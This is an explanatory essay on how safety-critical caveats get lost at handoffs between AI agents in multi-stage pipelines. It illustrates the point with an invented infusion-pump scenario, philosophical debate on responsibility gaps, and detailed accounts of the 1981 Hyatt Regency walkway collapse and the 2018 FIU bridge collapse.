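# Responsibility gaps at handoffs between AI agents in multi-stage pipelines

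## What AI agents hand to one another, and how responsibility for it can be lost

A multi-agent pipeline splits a job into stages, each done by a different AI agent or person working from the previous stage's output. A handoff is the point at which the work, and information about it, passes from one stage to the next. A condition that safety depends on can be lost at a handoff even when every agent does its own step correctly. This may create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no party had both the duty and the ability to prevent it. The problem is older than AI. Engineers encountered it in 1981, when walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed because of a connection that nobody had designed, and philosophers have argued for decades over whom to hold responsible when many people, or a machine, contributed to a harm.

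### What a later agent gets to see

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) with access to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats the process. This loop distinguishes it from a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

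In a customer-service system, a general agent may pass a customer on to a specialist, such as an agent that handles only refunds, an example given in OpenAI's documentation page *Handoffs*. In other systems, a main agent splits up a job and sends the parts to helpers, which Anthropic calls subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent normally starts without the main agent's conversation. The main agent passes it only the text of the assignment, so Anthropic tells developers to include any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. When the subagent finishes, only its final message goes back, and the main agent may summarise that message in its own answer. A caveat can therefore be lost at up to three points in a round trip: in the assignment, in the subagent's final message and in the main agent's summary.

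This design is meant to leave most things out. A subagent may read dozens of files to answer one question. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that everything kept in the context window (the text a model can use at one time) slows responses and raises the cost. The next stage therefore works from a handoff record, meaning the summary, plan, drawing or message it receives, and usually cannot see the work behind it.

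An AI agent usually hands the next agent only part of its context, but some systems pass on all of it. Anthropic's software offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. They describe customer-facing systems that pass the entire original context to the next agent, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

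Teams of agents can be large. By November 2026 Anthropic offered a separate tool for runs that coordinate "dozens to hundreds of agents". But few companies worked that way in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found that firms had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose, with coding as the main exception.

A receiving agent can also fill in missing information without asking. In an example constructed by Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent an accurate summary of the request, but the summary includes neither a departure airport nor a fare class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. That is usually right, and nothing in the summary contradicts it, so the agent buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

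### Four agents and an infusion pump

The same thing can happen where the cost is much higher than an air fare. Suppose (the case is invented) that a hospital uses four agents to set up an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug from a bag into a patient's vein. A doctor orders 2 mg of the drug an hour. The pump needs its rate as a volume, in millilitres an hour, so the setting depends on how concentrated the liquid in the bag is. The first agent finds no concentration in the order. It assumes 1 mg/mL and adds a note that a pharmacist must confirm this before the pump starts. The second agent then works out the rate:

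rate = dose ÷ concentration = 2 mg/h ÷ 1 mg/mL = 2 mL/h

Now suppose the bag really holds 2 mg/mL. At 2 mL an hour, the patient gets 2 × 2 = 4 mg an hour, twice the intended dose. The right setting would have been 1 mL an hour. Every calculation was correct, so rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

The concentration is a safety-critical assumption, a condition that must hold for the work to be safe. The missing confirmation is a blocker, an unmet condition that rules out an action (here, starting the pump) until someone resolves it. The pharmacist is the owner, the party named as responsible for confirming the assumption or resolving the blocker. The first agent's note includes all of this, but it could still be lost.

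| Agent | Step | Handoff record it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the order | "2 mg/h. Bag assumed to be 1 mg/mL. Do not start until a pharmacist confirms the concentration." |
| 2 | Calculates the rate | "Rate 2 mL/h at 1 mg/mL. Pharmacist to confirm." |
| 3 | Prepares the settings | "Set pump to 2 mL/h. Concentration 1 mg/mL." |
| 4 | Programs and starts the pump | None |

The second record omits the word "assumed", so 1 mg/mL now looks like a fact about the bag. It also replaces "do not start until" with a reminder, which doesn't forbid starting. The third agent then drops the reminder, because its job is to produce pump settings and a list of settings has no obvious place for someone else's unfinished check. Each omission is easy to defend by itself. Writing "pharmacy checks all bags" instead would arguably have been worse, since it would reassure anyone who had doubts. The fourth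 agent receives only two numbers, with nothing to indicate that it should wait.

Nobody told the pharmacist, either. The note named a pharmacist, but it went to another agent.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe part of this problem using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current models, which comply with any request inside it. In a long chain, each agent may then act as "an unthinking router" for whatever it receives. They would like agents to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous in its context. That might well have helped the second agent, whose input still contained the word "assumed", but it's hard to see how it would help the fourth,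 because earlier agents had already removed the ambiguity.

### Having the task, checking the assumption, answering for the outcome

People use the word "responsible" in at least three senses, and the pump example shows three of them. The second agent was responsible for the rate, meaning that its task was to calculate it. The pharmacist was responsible for the concentration, meaning that the pharmacist had to check it. If the patient comes to harm, the hospital, perhaps along with the firm that supplied the agents, will have to explain itself to the family and to a regulator. That makes the hospital an answerable party, which is a person or organisation that must account for the outcome, morally or in law.

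Writers on agents use "responsibility" in more than one of these senses. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends one arrangement for cases where the main agent "should stay responsible for the final answer". Here, responsibility means the task of composing the answer, with the specialists as helpers. Tomašev and colleagues use the word more broadly. They insist that delegation assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, and under their proposed scheme an agent is accountable for everything it took on, including the parts it passed to others.

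At present only people and organisations answer for outcomes. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) adopts Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a profession or the public. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agent can produce an explanation on request, though the explanation may be worth little. Making an agent face consequences is harder because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents' identities are transient and deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. The fourth agent might cease to exist a minute after it started the pump, and a new copy could do the same job the next morning with no trace of what happened. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable party to answer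 for each agent, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it.

Like an AI agent, a hospital is not a person, but Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that society can fine or condemn an organisation without first settling whether it is a moral agent.

This could change. Johnson surveys writers who take seriously the idea that machines might one day bear responsibility themselves, some of them by analogy with corporations. Tomašev and colleagues would have agents post a financial bond before starting a task and lose it if the work turns out to be bad. Even then somebody's money would stand behind the bond. (How the law should divide the burden, and how easily blame lands on the nurse nearest the pump, depends on what rules exist for delegated work.)

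### Do the machines make the gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manual specifies what the device will do. By accepting the manual, the operator takes over control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer. If the device departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

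Matthias argues that machines that learn break this arrangement. He imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with estimates of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover's decision rested partly on data it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. Because he thinks society will not give such machines up, he concludes that law and morality have to deal with the gap.

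Language-model agents fit this only in part. Matthias's machines change their own rules while they operate, but Tomašev and colleagues note that today's models do not readily support continual learning. Matthias also observes that as designers lose control over a machine, its operating environment gains influence over what it does, and this applies to them better. The fourth agent's environment includes whatever the third agent wrote, which no programmer composed and perhaps no person read.

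The other classic account, the problem of many hands, does not depend on intelligent machines. Thompson (1980) was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the usual solutions, hierarchical and collective responsibility, and defended personal responsibility with two tests. In the later restatement, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The pharmacist meets the first test, because the failure to check was a cause of the overdose, but not the second, because the pharmacist did not know that a check was due. Thompson also concedes that a large disaster may exceed the sum of the blame that individuals bear for it.

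In the main reply to Matthias, Johnson argues that whether a gap ever arises depends on "human choices not technological complexity". She separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one. People can decide to use a machine that nobody can fully predict without also accepting an arrangement in which nobody answers for it. Strict liability is an existing example, since it makes a party pay for harm it could not have controlled. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. On their view, either the harm is blameless or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers or regulators. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares the ways people have defined the concept, finds the concept itself defective, and proposes splitting it in two.

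None of these arguments was made about the pump, but Johnson's seems to fit it best. Nothing in the case is mysterious, and a pharmacist could have read the label on the bag in a few seconds. During the run there was a gap in the sense defined at the start, because the pharmacist didn't know about the duty to check, and the fourth agent could have held off but nothing in its record required it to. There is no such gap at the level of the hospital, which chose to rely on a sentence of free text to convey a prohibition and could have set the pump not to start without a pharmacist's confirmation.

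Thompson's treatment of ignorance suggests that the hospital could not excuse itself by saying that nobody can predict which sentence a model will leave out. Executives can be responsible for a lapse they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Each published account of agents losing caveats makes the excuse weaker. It is stronger for a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen, and perhaps for what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, where harm results from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive.

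Thompson proposes that, besides looking for the culprit after a failure, organisations give named people the duty, in advance, of monitoring how the organisation is structured and changing it where it is likely to fail. Thompson admits that this adds hands, though hands "with more precisely defined responsibilities". In the hospital, someone would be in charge of the handoffs, whatever the drug. Thompson wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but warns that the two requirements are in tension. The person most likely to notice that the third agent's template has no room for a pharmacist's check may well be the person who wrote the template, who is not independent.

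## The Hyatt Regency walkways, 1981: a connection that nobody designed

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell during a dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. The hotel had been open for a year. Between 1,500 and 2,000 people were at the dance, but according to the structural engineer Bernhardt (2016), in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, fewer than ten were on the fourth-floor walkway and fewer than 60 were on the second-floor walkway directly below it. Bernhardt also reports that federal investigators ruled out poor workmanship and materials as contributing factors and found that the dancing added little to the load. The structure failed at a steel connection that the engineers thought the steel firm would design, while the steel firm thought the engineers had already designed it.

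G.C.E. International, which had another name at the time, did the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, was the engineer of record, the licensed engineer who seals a project's design and is responsible for it. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, worked under Gillum and ran the job from day to day. Havens Steel, the fabricator, made the steelwork and put it up.

G.C.E. sent Havens structural drawings of its design. A detailer turned these into shop drawings, which tell a workshop how to cut and drill each piece, and the shop drawings went back to G.C.E. for approval. Havens could not start any part of the work until G.C.E. had approved the shop drawings for it, according to *1981: Kansas City Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse*, a chapter in the textbook *Engineering Ethics: An Industrial Perspective*. The design therefore had to pass between firms at least twice before anyone cut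 steel, and it actually passed between them more often than that.

### How the walkways hung

The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the collapse. Its report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), describes three walkways across the hotel's atrium. The fourth-floor walkway hung from the roof on six steel rods, and the second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor one. The third-floor walkway hung off to one side from its own rods and stayed up.

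Each walkway was about 120 feet long. Its ends rested on the hotel's two main buildings, and three cross-beams supported it in between, with a rod at each end of each beam. Each beam was a hollow box made of two C-shaped steel channels welded together along their open edges. Each rod ran through a hole in the box, and the beam sat on a nut underneath. The nut pushed up against the welded seam, with no plate to spread the force and no stiffeners inside the box.

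On the night of the dance, the weld along the bottom of one box beam split. The edges of the channels bent upwards and the nut slipped through the hole. Because there was no backup, if one connection on a walkway failed, the rest would fail too. The fourth-floor walkway fell and took the second-floor one down with it.

### The drawing that left G.C.E.

Early plans put the walkways on columns, but a later change hung them from the roof. The project was "fast track", meaning that builders often started work before the designers had finished. Bernhardt's chronology, which follows the engineer Gregory Luth's earlier one, begins with a handoff inside G.C.E. The first project engineer and the senior designer, who both knew the background to the design, left the firm early in the process, and other people had to complete the design.

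The rods show how much could get lost between one version of the design and the next. They were originally to be 1¾ inches thick. In ordinary steel, rods of that size could safely carry 41.0 kips each (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), just above the 40.7 kips that the building code required of the rods below the roof. The final rods were only 1¼ inches thick. Each could safely carry about 34.9 kips in the high-strength steel that the designers intended, but only 20.9 in the ordinary steel specified in the drawings sent to Havens. The rods did not break, but they had about half the required capacity, and most of the shortfall came from specifying the wrong steel.

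More information about the connection was lost. Duncan's preliminary sketches gave loads for it, but the drawings that G.C.E. issued left some of them out. Judge Smith (1988) reported this in the appeal court's ruling in the engineers' disciplinary case, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*. The drawings also omitted the special weld that the box beams needed, as well as the stiffeners and bearing plates.

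Duncan testified that he meant Havens to design the connection, but his structural drawings included a detailed view of it. The textbook chapter explains that, by a convention between engineers and fabricators, a detailed view meant the engineer had designed the connection. If the drawings didn't include one, the fabricator's detailer would pick a suitable connection from the steel industry's standard manual. Havens therefore reasonably took the connection as finished.

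A blank space might well have been safer than the sketch. The standard manual had no ready-made answer for a box beam with a rod through its seam, so a detailer who found nothing on the sheet would probably have had to ask. In the infusion-pump example, an assumed concentration came to look like a fact once someone dropped the word "assumed". Here a rough idea came to look like a finished design because of the kind of drawing it appeared in. (The comparison is an inference. The people who investigated the Hyatt were not thinking about software.)

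### One rod becomes two

In G.C.E.'s design, each rod ran from the roof, through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. This was awkward to make because the fourth-floor beam had to sit on a nut partway down a very long rod, so much of the rod would have to be threaded. Havens proposed using two shorter rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from a point four inches further in along that beam down to the second-floor beam.

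Splitting the rod in two puts more load on the upper connection, though it's easy to see it as the same design in two pieces. The effect is the same as when two people hang from a rope, each gripping it with their own hands, and the lower person lets go and holds the upper person's ankles instead. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands have to hold two people.

The Bureau's load calculation, which the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* quotes at length, works in the same way. The code required designers to allow for a load of 20.3 kips from each walkway at each connection. With one continuous rod, the fourth-floor beam passed only its own walkway's load to the rod:

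load on the fourth-floor connection = 20.3 kips

With two rods, the second-floor walkway pulled down on the fourth-floor beam, and the nut under that beam had to hold up both:

load on the fourth-floor connection = 20.3 + 20.3 ≈ 40.7 kips

(The last digit differs because of rounding.) The design change increased the load only on the fourth-floor connection. The upper rod carried about 40.7 kips in either design, and the load in the lower rod was also unchanged.

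The connection would have been too weak even without the change. To meet the code, a connection had to carry at least 1.67 times its design load before failing, which gives a margin for bad steel, bad welds and unexpected crowds. With one rod, the design load was 20.3 kips, so the requirement was 1.67 × 20.3 = 33.9 kips. In the Bureau's tests, single-rod connections failed at about 20.5 kips on average, which is 60 per cent of the requirement.

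| Fourth-floor connection | One rod, as drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Strength required (design load × 1.67) | 33.9 kips | 68.0 kips |
| Strength from tests | about 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Strength as a share of the requirement | 60% | 27% |

Published figures for the strength of the finished connection vary, mostly because writers compare different things. Bernhardt compares the tested strength of 18.6 kips with the design load of 40.7 kips, which gives 46 per cent. This fairly shows that the connection could not hold its design load, but it leaves out the safety margin. The tested strength was 27 per cent of the design load with the margin included, or 30 per cent if the connection was as strong as the single-rod average of 20.5 kips.

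Smith's figure is harder to explain. According to a footnote in the ruling, the Bureau found that the finished connection had 31 per cent of the required strength. But 31 per cent of 68.0 is 21.1 kips, which is more than either test figure. The 21.1 kips looks more like an estimate of the load on the connection when it failed, and the ruling may give that load as the connection's strength by mistake.

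A rough calculation from the walkways' weight supports that reading. Smith gives their combined weight as 142,000 pounds, or 71 kips each. The buildings held up the ends, so each of the six connections on a walkway carried about an eighth of its weight, or 8.9 kips. As built, a fourth-floor connection carried that share of both walkways, about 17.8 kips, before anyone stepped onto them. If it could hold 18.6 kips, it could have held the added weight of about five adults. The true margin must have varied from weld to weld, and people don't spread themselves evenly, but it was clearly very small.

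With a single rod, the same connection would have carried 8.9 kips of steel and concrete, less than half its strength. This fits Bernhardt's summary of the Bureau's findings, in which the original design would have held the load that evening. Even so, the original design was not necessarily safe. The third-floor walkway hung by itself, so its connections carried roughly what the one-rod design would have put on the other walkways' connections. It survived that night, but Smith notes a "high probability" that it would have failed at some point in the building's life.

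### A telephone call and a request that never came

The parties never agreed on how the change was approved. Havens testified that it telephoned G.C.E. for approval, but G.C.E. denied receiving the call, according to Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017), a case study for engineering students. The case study assumes for teaching purposes that the call took place, then encourages students to assume the opposite.

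Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), gives a different account in a 2007 ethics column. He writes that Havens did ask by telephone, and that the structural engineer approved the two rods on the understanding that Havens would send a written request for formal approval, which it never did. Bernhardt's account is similar. Both are hard to reconcile with a flat denial that anyone called. Luth (2000), in *Chronology and Context of the Hyatt Regency Collapse*, writes that litigation kept many of the facts from the public and that some never came out even in the litigation, so the question may stay open.

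The disciplinary case didn't depend on the call. Smith treats it as established that Havens proposed the change to Duncan and that Duncan approved it. One of the hotel's architects also testified to asking Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound and being told it was. The engineers replied that the conversation had been about appearance, but Smith did not believe this because an architect would have little reason to consult a structural engineer about that.

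If Hoke and Bernhardt are right about the condition, it was a blocker, meaning no one should have relied on the two-rod design until G.C.E. had received a written request and reviewed it. But Havens had an informal yes and carried on drawing. G.C.E. could expect a formal request to prompt a proper review later, and when none arrived, nothing reminded anyone. Havens was supposed to send the request, but neither account names a person at either firm whose job was to notice that it was missing. A missing letter is easy to overlook, particularly on a hurried job with hundreds of other connections.

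### Ten days in February

Havens had just begun the shop drawings when its workload jumped, so it handed them to an outside firm, WRW Engineering. The detailer there found the two-rod connection already on the sheet, with no loads beside it and no flag asking for a design check. Concluding that someone had already designed it, the detailer did no calculations. A steel checker goes over the drawings after a detailer finishes, but checks only the detailer's own work. That review would catch a wrong dimension but wouldn't reveal that nobody had designed the connection.

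G.C.E. received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979, with a request for quick approval, and returned them, stamped, on 26 February. A technician at G.C.E. compared the sizes and materials on them with those on the structural drawings, and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two.

Bernhardt reports that Duncan answered the question about the steel from memory and without his full attention. When asked about the change, Duncan told the technician that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". This was true of the rods, because the force in each length was the same in both designs, but not of the fourth-floor connection. A person thinking about rods could easily miss that. The technician, whose job didn't include calculating connections, had no obvious reason to press the point with the engineer in charge.

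Duncan could have found the problem himself. The shop drawings did not show the connection assembled, and engineers usually put the pieces together, on paper or mentally, to see what they formed. Smith records that Duncan didn't do this. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of any such connection, but nobody made one. Duncan testified that he had done one of the necessary calculations, but the firm's files contained no record of it. According to Hoke, Duncan spot-checked parts of the drawings, and Gillum, relying on his team, then sealed the drawings without checking every calculation himself.

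Texas A&M University dates Duncan's Missouri licence to 27 February 1979, the day after the drawings went back. State law allowed unlicensed engineers to work under a licensed one who supervised them and checked their work. If the date is right, the law required Gillum to check Duncan's work.

G.C.E.'s stamp meant that the shop drawings conformed to the design concept and the information in the contract documents. Havens took it as permission to build. Even a careful comparison with the structural drawings would not have shown whether the connection was adequate, because those drawings didn't contain an adequate connection to compare it with.

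### A report that everything was fine

There was another chance to catch the flaw in the walkway design after 14 October 1979, when more than 2,700 square feet of the atrium roof fell in during construction. The cause was bad workmanship, unrelated to the walkways. The owner, Crown Center Redevelopment, hired an outside engineering firm to inspect the hotel, but the firm's contract was mainly about the cause of the roof failure and didn't require it to check anything else.

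The owner and the architect therefore paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum told the owner's representative that he "would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The construction manager specifically asked for a check of the walkway steel, including the connections, and Duncan later said that this had been done. G.C.E. told the architects in its written report that it had checked the "suspended bridges" and found them satisfactory. But Smith found that the engineers had checked only the roof steel. During this work someone again questioned the grade of the hanger rods, and nobody followed it up this time either.

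Until then, people had left things out, and a sceptical reader could still have noticed the gaps, but the report filled the gap with a false statement. The owner had asked the right firm the right question, paid for the answer and got it in writing. With no structural engineers of its own, the owner then had little reason to keep asking.

### Whose job was it?

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. in February 1984. A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and issued a 442-page decision in November 1985. The board revoked the engineers' licences and the firm's certificate on 22 January 1986, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations on 26 January 1988. Some of these dates come from an order of the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing, which accepted the surrender of Gillum's Wisconsin licence in 1988 after he had also lost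 his registration in Alabama and Colorado.

The engineers' main defence was that structural engineers customarily left steel connections to the fabricator, so they had been entitled to rely on Havens. Bernhardt confirms that engineers around Kansas City usually delegated the design of most typical steel connections, and Smith accepts that an engineer could choose to do so. Havens also had engineers capable of designing this connection.

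But the custom covered only typical connections. Smith's ruling distinguishes simple connections, which a fabricator can look up in the standard manual, from those that need an engineer because they carry concentrated loads or because the structure falls if they fail. The box-beam connection needed an engineer for both reasons. An engineer who wanted the fabricator to design a connection also had to indicate this on the drawings, and Duncan's drawings did not. So the defence looks weak even if one accepts everything the engineers said about local practice. In *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer, concludes that either firm could have designed the connection, and that neither did because the drawings were ambiguous.

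The court held that custom could not override a statute, so it didn't need to settle what was customary. Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any plans responsible for the whole engineering project, unless the engineer attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none. The duty was therefore non-delegable, meaning that G.C.E. could give the work to someone else but would still be responsible for the result. Smith added that the legislature could change the law if letting engineers rely on fabricators would serve the public better, but it had not done so.

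The court also upheld the finding of gross negligence, which the commission had defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". It judged the engineers' conduct as a whole. Any one of their errors might have been harmless without the others. For example, a proper review of the shop drawings could have made up for the flaws in the original drawings. The engineers had breached their duty by the time the defective design went into the building, so the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. The court reversed only the finding that Gillum's failure to carry out the atrium check was misconduct in its own right. The evidence supported that finding, but the board had not included the charge in the complaint.

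The Hyatt had no responsibility gap in law under the definition used for the infusion pump, because Duncan had a duty to make sure the connection was safe and could have done the calculation. Unlike the pharmacist in the pump example, who never learned that a check was due, Duncan saw the drawings, heard the technician's question and received a specific request to inspect the walkways. The gap was in what people believed, since everyone involved seems to have thought that the calculation was someone else's task or that someone had already done it.

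The Missouri statute was already in force when G.C.E. issued its drawings. It specified who would be accountable for a failure about as clearly as a law can, but nobody checked the connection. This is some evidence that naming an accountable party isn't enough by itself, though we can't tell from one case how many other connections engineers checked because their licences were at stake.

### The engineers' side

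Gillum made a moral argument as well as a legal one. He said at the hearing that his seal did not make him responsible for the later shop drawings, because the people who prepared them were not under his direction and "I had no authority over these employees". This is close to Matthias's principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control. The argument is serious because Gillum could not tell a detailer at WRW what to do, and probably did not know what the detailer had assumed.

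Gillum could still have stopped the work by not approving the drawings, because Havens could not build anything until G.C.E. approved them. He could also have asked for a calculation without having authority over another firm's staff.

Gillum said that he was responsible for about ten associate engineers, each running six or seven projects at once. With 60 or 70 projects, he could not oversee every part of each design, so he entrusted each project to the associate in charge. This workload makes his position easier to understand, but it also counts against him. The Missouri system relied on the judgement of one identifiable person per project, and a person with 60 projects can't exercise much judgement about any one box beam.

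G.C.E. also asked three times for someone to be on site during construction to check the fabrication. The owner did not act on the requests because of the cost. Bernhardt thinks a qualified structural engineer on site might have drawn attention to the connection, and that may be right, since two rods in place of one would have been easy to see. But an inspector normally compares the steel with the approved drawings, and here it matched them. Bernhardt also cautions against using site visits to find design errors. The owner's refusal removed another chance to notice the problem, and it deserves more attention than it gets in the ruling, which was about the engineers' licences and had no power over the owner's budget. But the refusal doesn't explain why G.C.E. reported checking walkways that it hadn't checked.

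ASCE's conduct committee rejected Gillum's argument that each person was responsible for their own part of the work, and recommended expelling him. The society's board instead suspended him for three years, holding that he was "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct. A grand jury found no evidence that the designers had committed a crime. The board and the court agreed that Gillum had to answer for the design, but they disagreed about how much blame he deserved. In judging his blame, the court took account of his refusal to accept that the responsibility was his.

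In *The Engineer of Record and Design Responsibility* (2000), Gillum still listed as a fundamental question whether engineers could delegate design responsibility "in today's construction market".

### What was missing at each handoff

Most of the missing information would have fitted in a line or two. The table follows Hoke and Bernhardt's order of events, including the disputed telephone call.

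| Handoff | What the next party received | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| G.C.E.'s first design team to its successors | A design in progress | The background to the design, which the departing engineers knew |
| G.C.E. to Havens, structural drawings | A detailed view of the connection | Its loads; a statement that Havens was to design it; the high-strength grade of the rods; the special weld, stiffeners and bearing plates |
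| Havens to G.C.E., by telephone | A proposal to use two rods | The written request; the new load on the fourth-floor connection, 40.7 kips |
| Havens to WRW | Unfinished shop drawings showing two rods | The loads; a flag saying that nobody had designed the connection; the condition on G.C.E.'s approval |
| Havens to G.C.E., for review | 42 shop drawings and a request for speed | A view of the assembled connection; a warning that no calculation lay behind it |
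| Duncan to the technician | "Basically the same" | Any calculation for the connection; the correct grade of steel |
| G.C.E. to Havens, approval | Stamped drawings | The fact that nobody at G.C.E. had checked the connection |
| G.C.E. to the owner and architect, after the roof fell | A report that the walkways were satisfactory | The fact that G.C.E. had checked only the roof steel |

The 40.7-kip load differs from most of the other entries. Duncan had loads in his sketches and left them off the drawings, so a better handoff record could have preserved them. But there is no sign that anyone had calculated the new load on the connection before the walkways fell, so no one could have passed it on. A required field for the load on the change request might have helped, because someone would have had to add up the load to fill it in.

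## The Florida International University bridge, 2018: a check that missed the error and cracks that did not stop work

The designers of a Miami footbridge that collapsed in 2018 had calculated the strength of the joint that failed, unlike at the Hyatt, where nobody calculated whether the connection was strong enough. But their calculation was wrong, and a second firm certified the design. The joint cracked 19 days before the bridge fell, and every firm on the project knew about the cracks.

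The bridge was meant to link Florida International University (FIU) with the city of Sweetwater across an eight-lane road. Builders cast the 174-foot main span beside the road and moved it onto its supports on 10 March. On the afternoon of 15 March it fell on cars waiting at a red light. The collapse killed five people in the cars and one worker on the bridge, and injured ten others.

The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (Ayub, 2019), published earlier by the workplace-safety agency OSHA, reached similar conclusions about the design and the cracks. The two accounts are not fully independent. OSHA did its own interviews and structural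 analysis, but the NTSB removed it from the NTSB investigation for publishing large parts of an unreleased NTSB draft.

FIU owned the project and hired a contractor, MCM, to design and build the bridge. MCM subcontracted the design to FIGG Bridge Engineers, which supplied the engineer of record. FIGG hired another firm, Louis Berger, to review the design, and FIU hired Bolton, Perez to inspect the construction. The Florida Department of Transportation ("the state" below) supervised the project and controlled the road.

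### The joint at the north end

The bridge was a concrete truss with a single row of slanting and upright members down the middle, whereas most truss bridges are steel and have a truss along each side. Losing one member could therefore bring down the whole span. Ayub notes that FIU's own design criteria favored steel and advised against members whose loss could do this. The selection committee, which didn't include the firm that wrote the criteria, chose the design mainly for its looks.

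Near the north end, a slanting member called member 11 met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees. The weight of the span pushed it downwards and outwards, so its foot tended to slide off the end of the deck. Steel bars crossing the joint resisted the sliding, as did friction, which grew as the member pressed harder on the deck.

FIGG's design set the sliding force too low, at 978 kips. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the span with different software and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips.

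One of FIGG's own models had given 1,990 kips, and the NTSB could not determine why FIGG didn't use that figure. The model represented the finished bridge, in which a tower and a second span would have helped brace the joint. Perhaps the designers thought the figure didn't apply to the joint by itself, but that would not explain why their figure for the unbraced span was so low.

FIGG also set the joint's strength too high. Its calculation amounted to this:

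strength = 0.9 × (strength of the steel bars + force pressing the joint together)

The bars contributed 288 kips in both FIGG's calculation and the federal check. The difference was in the pressing force:

FIGG: 0.9 × (288 + 1,233) = 1,369 kips

Federal check: 0.9 × (288 + 967) = 1,130 kips

Designers overstate a bridge's weight as a precaution when the weight threatens a joint. FIGG also overstated it by 25 per cent where the weight helped hold the joint together, which made the calculation less cautious. FIGG included the weight of pedestrians too, although the bridge might be empty.

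| | FIGG's design | Federal check |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding force | 978 kips | 1,806–1,846 kips |
| Strength of the joint | 1,369 kips | 1,130 kips |
| Force as a share of strength | 71% | 160–163% |

The load error mattered more than the strength error. If only the strength were corrected, the joint would still have passed on paper, at 87 per cent, but under the corrected load it would have failed even at the strength FIGG claimed.

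FIGG's calculations also assumed that workers would roughen the hardened deck before pouring member 11 on top of it. Its drawings included that instruction for some other joints but not for this one, and investigators found that nobody had deliberately roughened the surface. The omission is partly excusable because the state's standard specification required builders to roughen such surfaces anyway. But the NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface.

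### What the reviewer checked

Because the design was unusual, Florida required an independent, qualified firm to verify it. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices. The state told FIGG in June 2016 that this would not meet the requirement, so FIGG had to find an outside reviewer, which it had not budgeted for.

Louis Berger bid $110,000 for ten weeks' work and warned that a lower fee might mean "less effort/value". Two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

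Louis Berger was not qualified to do the check. In 2013 the state had turned down its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers' résumés did not show enough experience. But the state's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and the firm told FIGG that it was. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and the state did not check its own files.

Louis Berger modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces in its members, but did not analyse the joints or any stage of construction. Its engineer told the NTSB that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money. The original bid had covered the joints, and investigators found no evidence that the contract's scope had changed.

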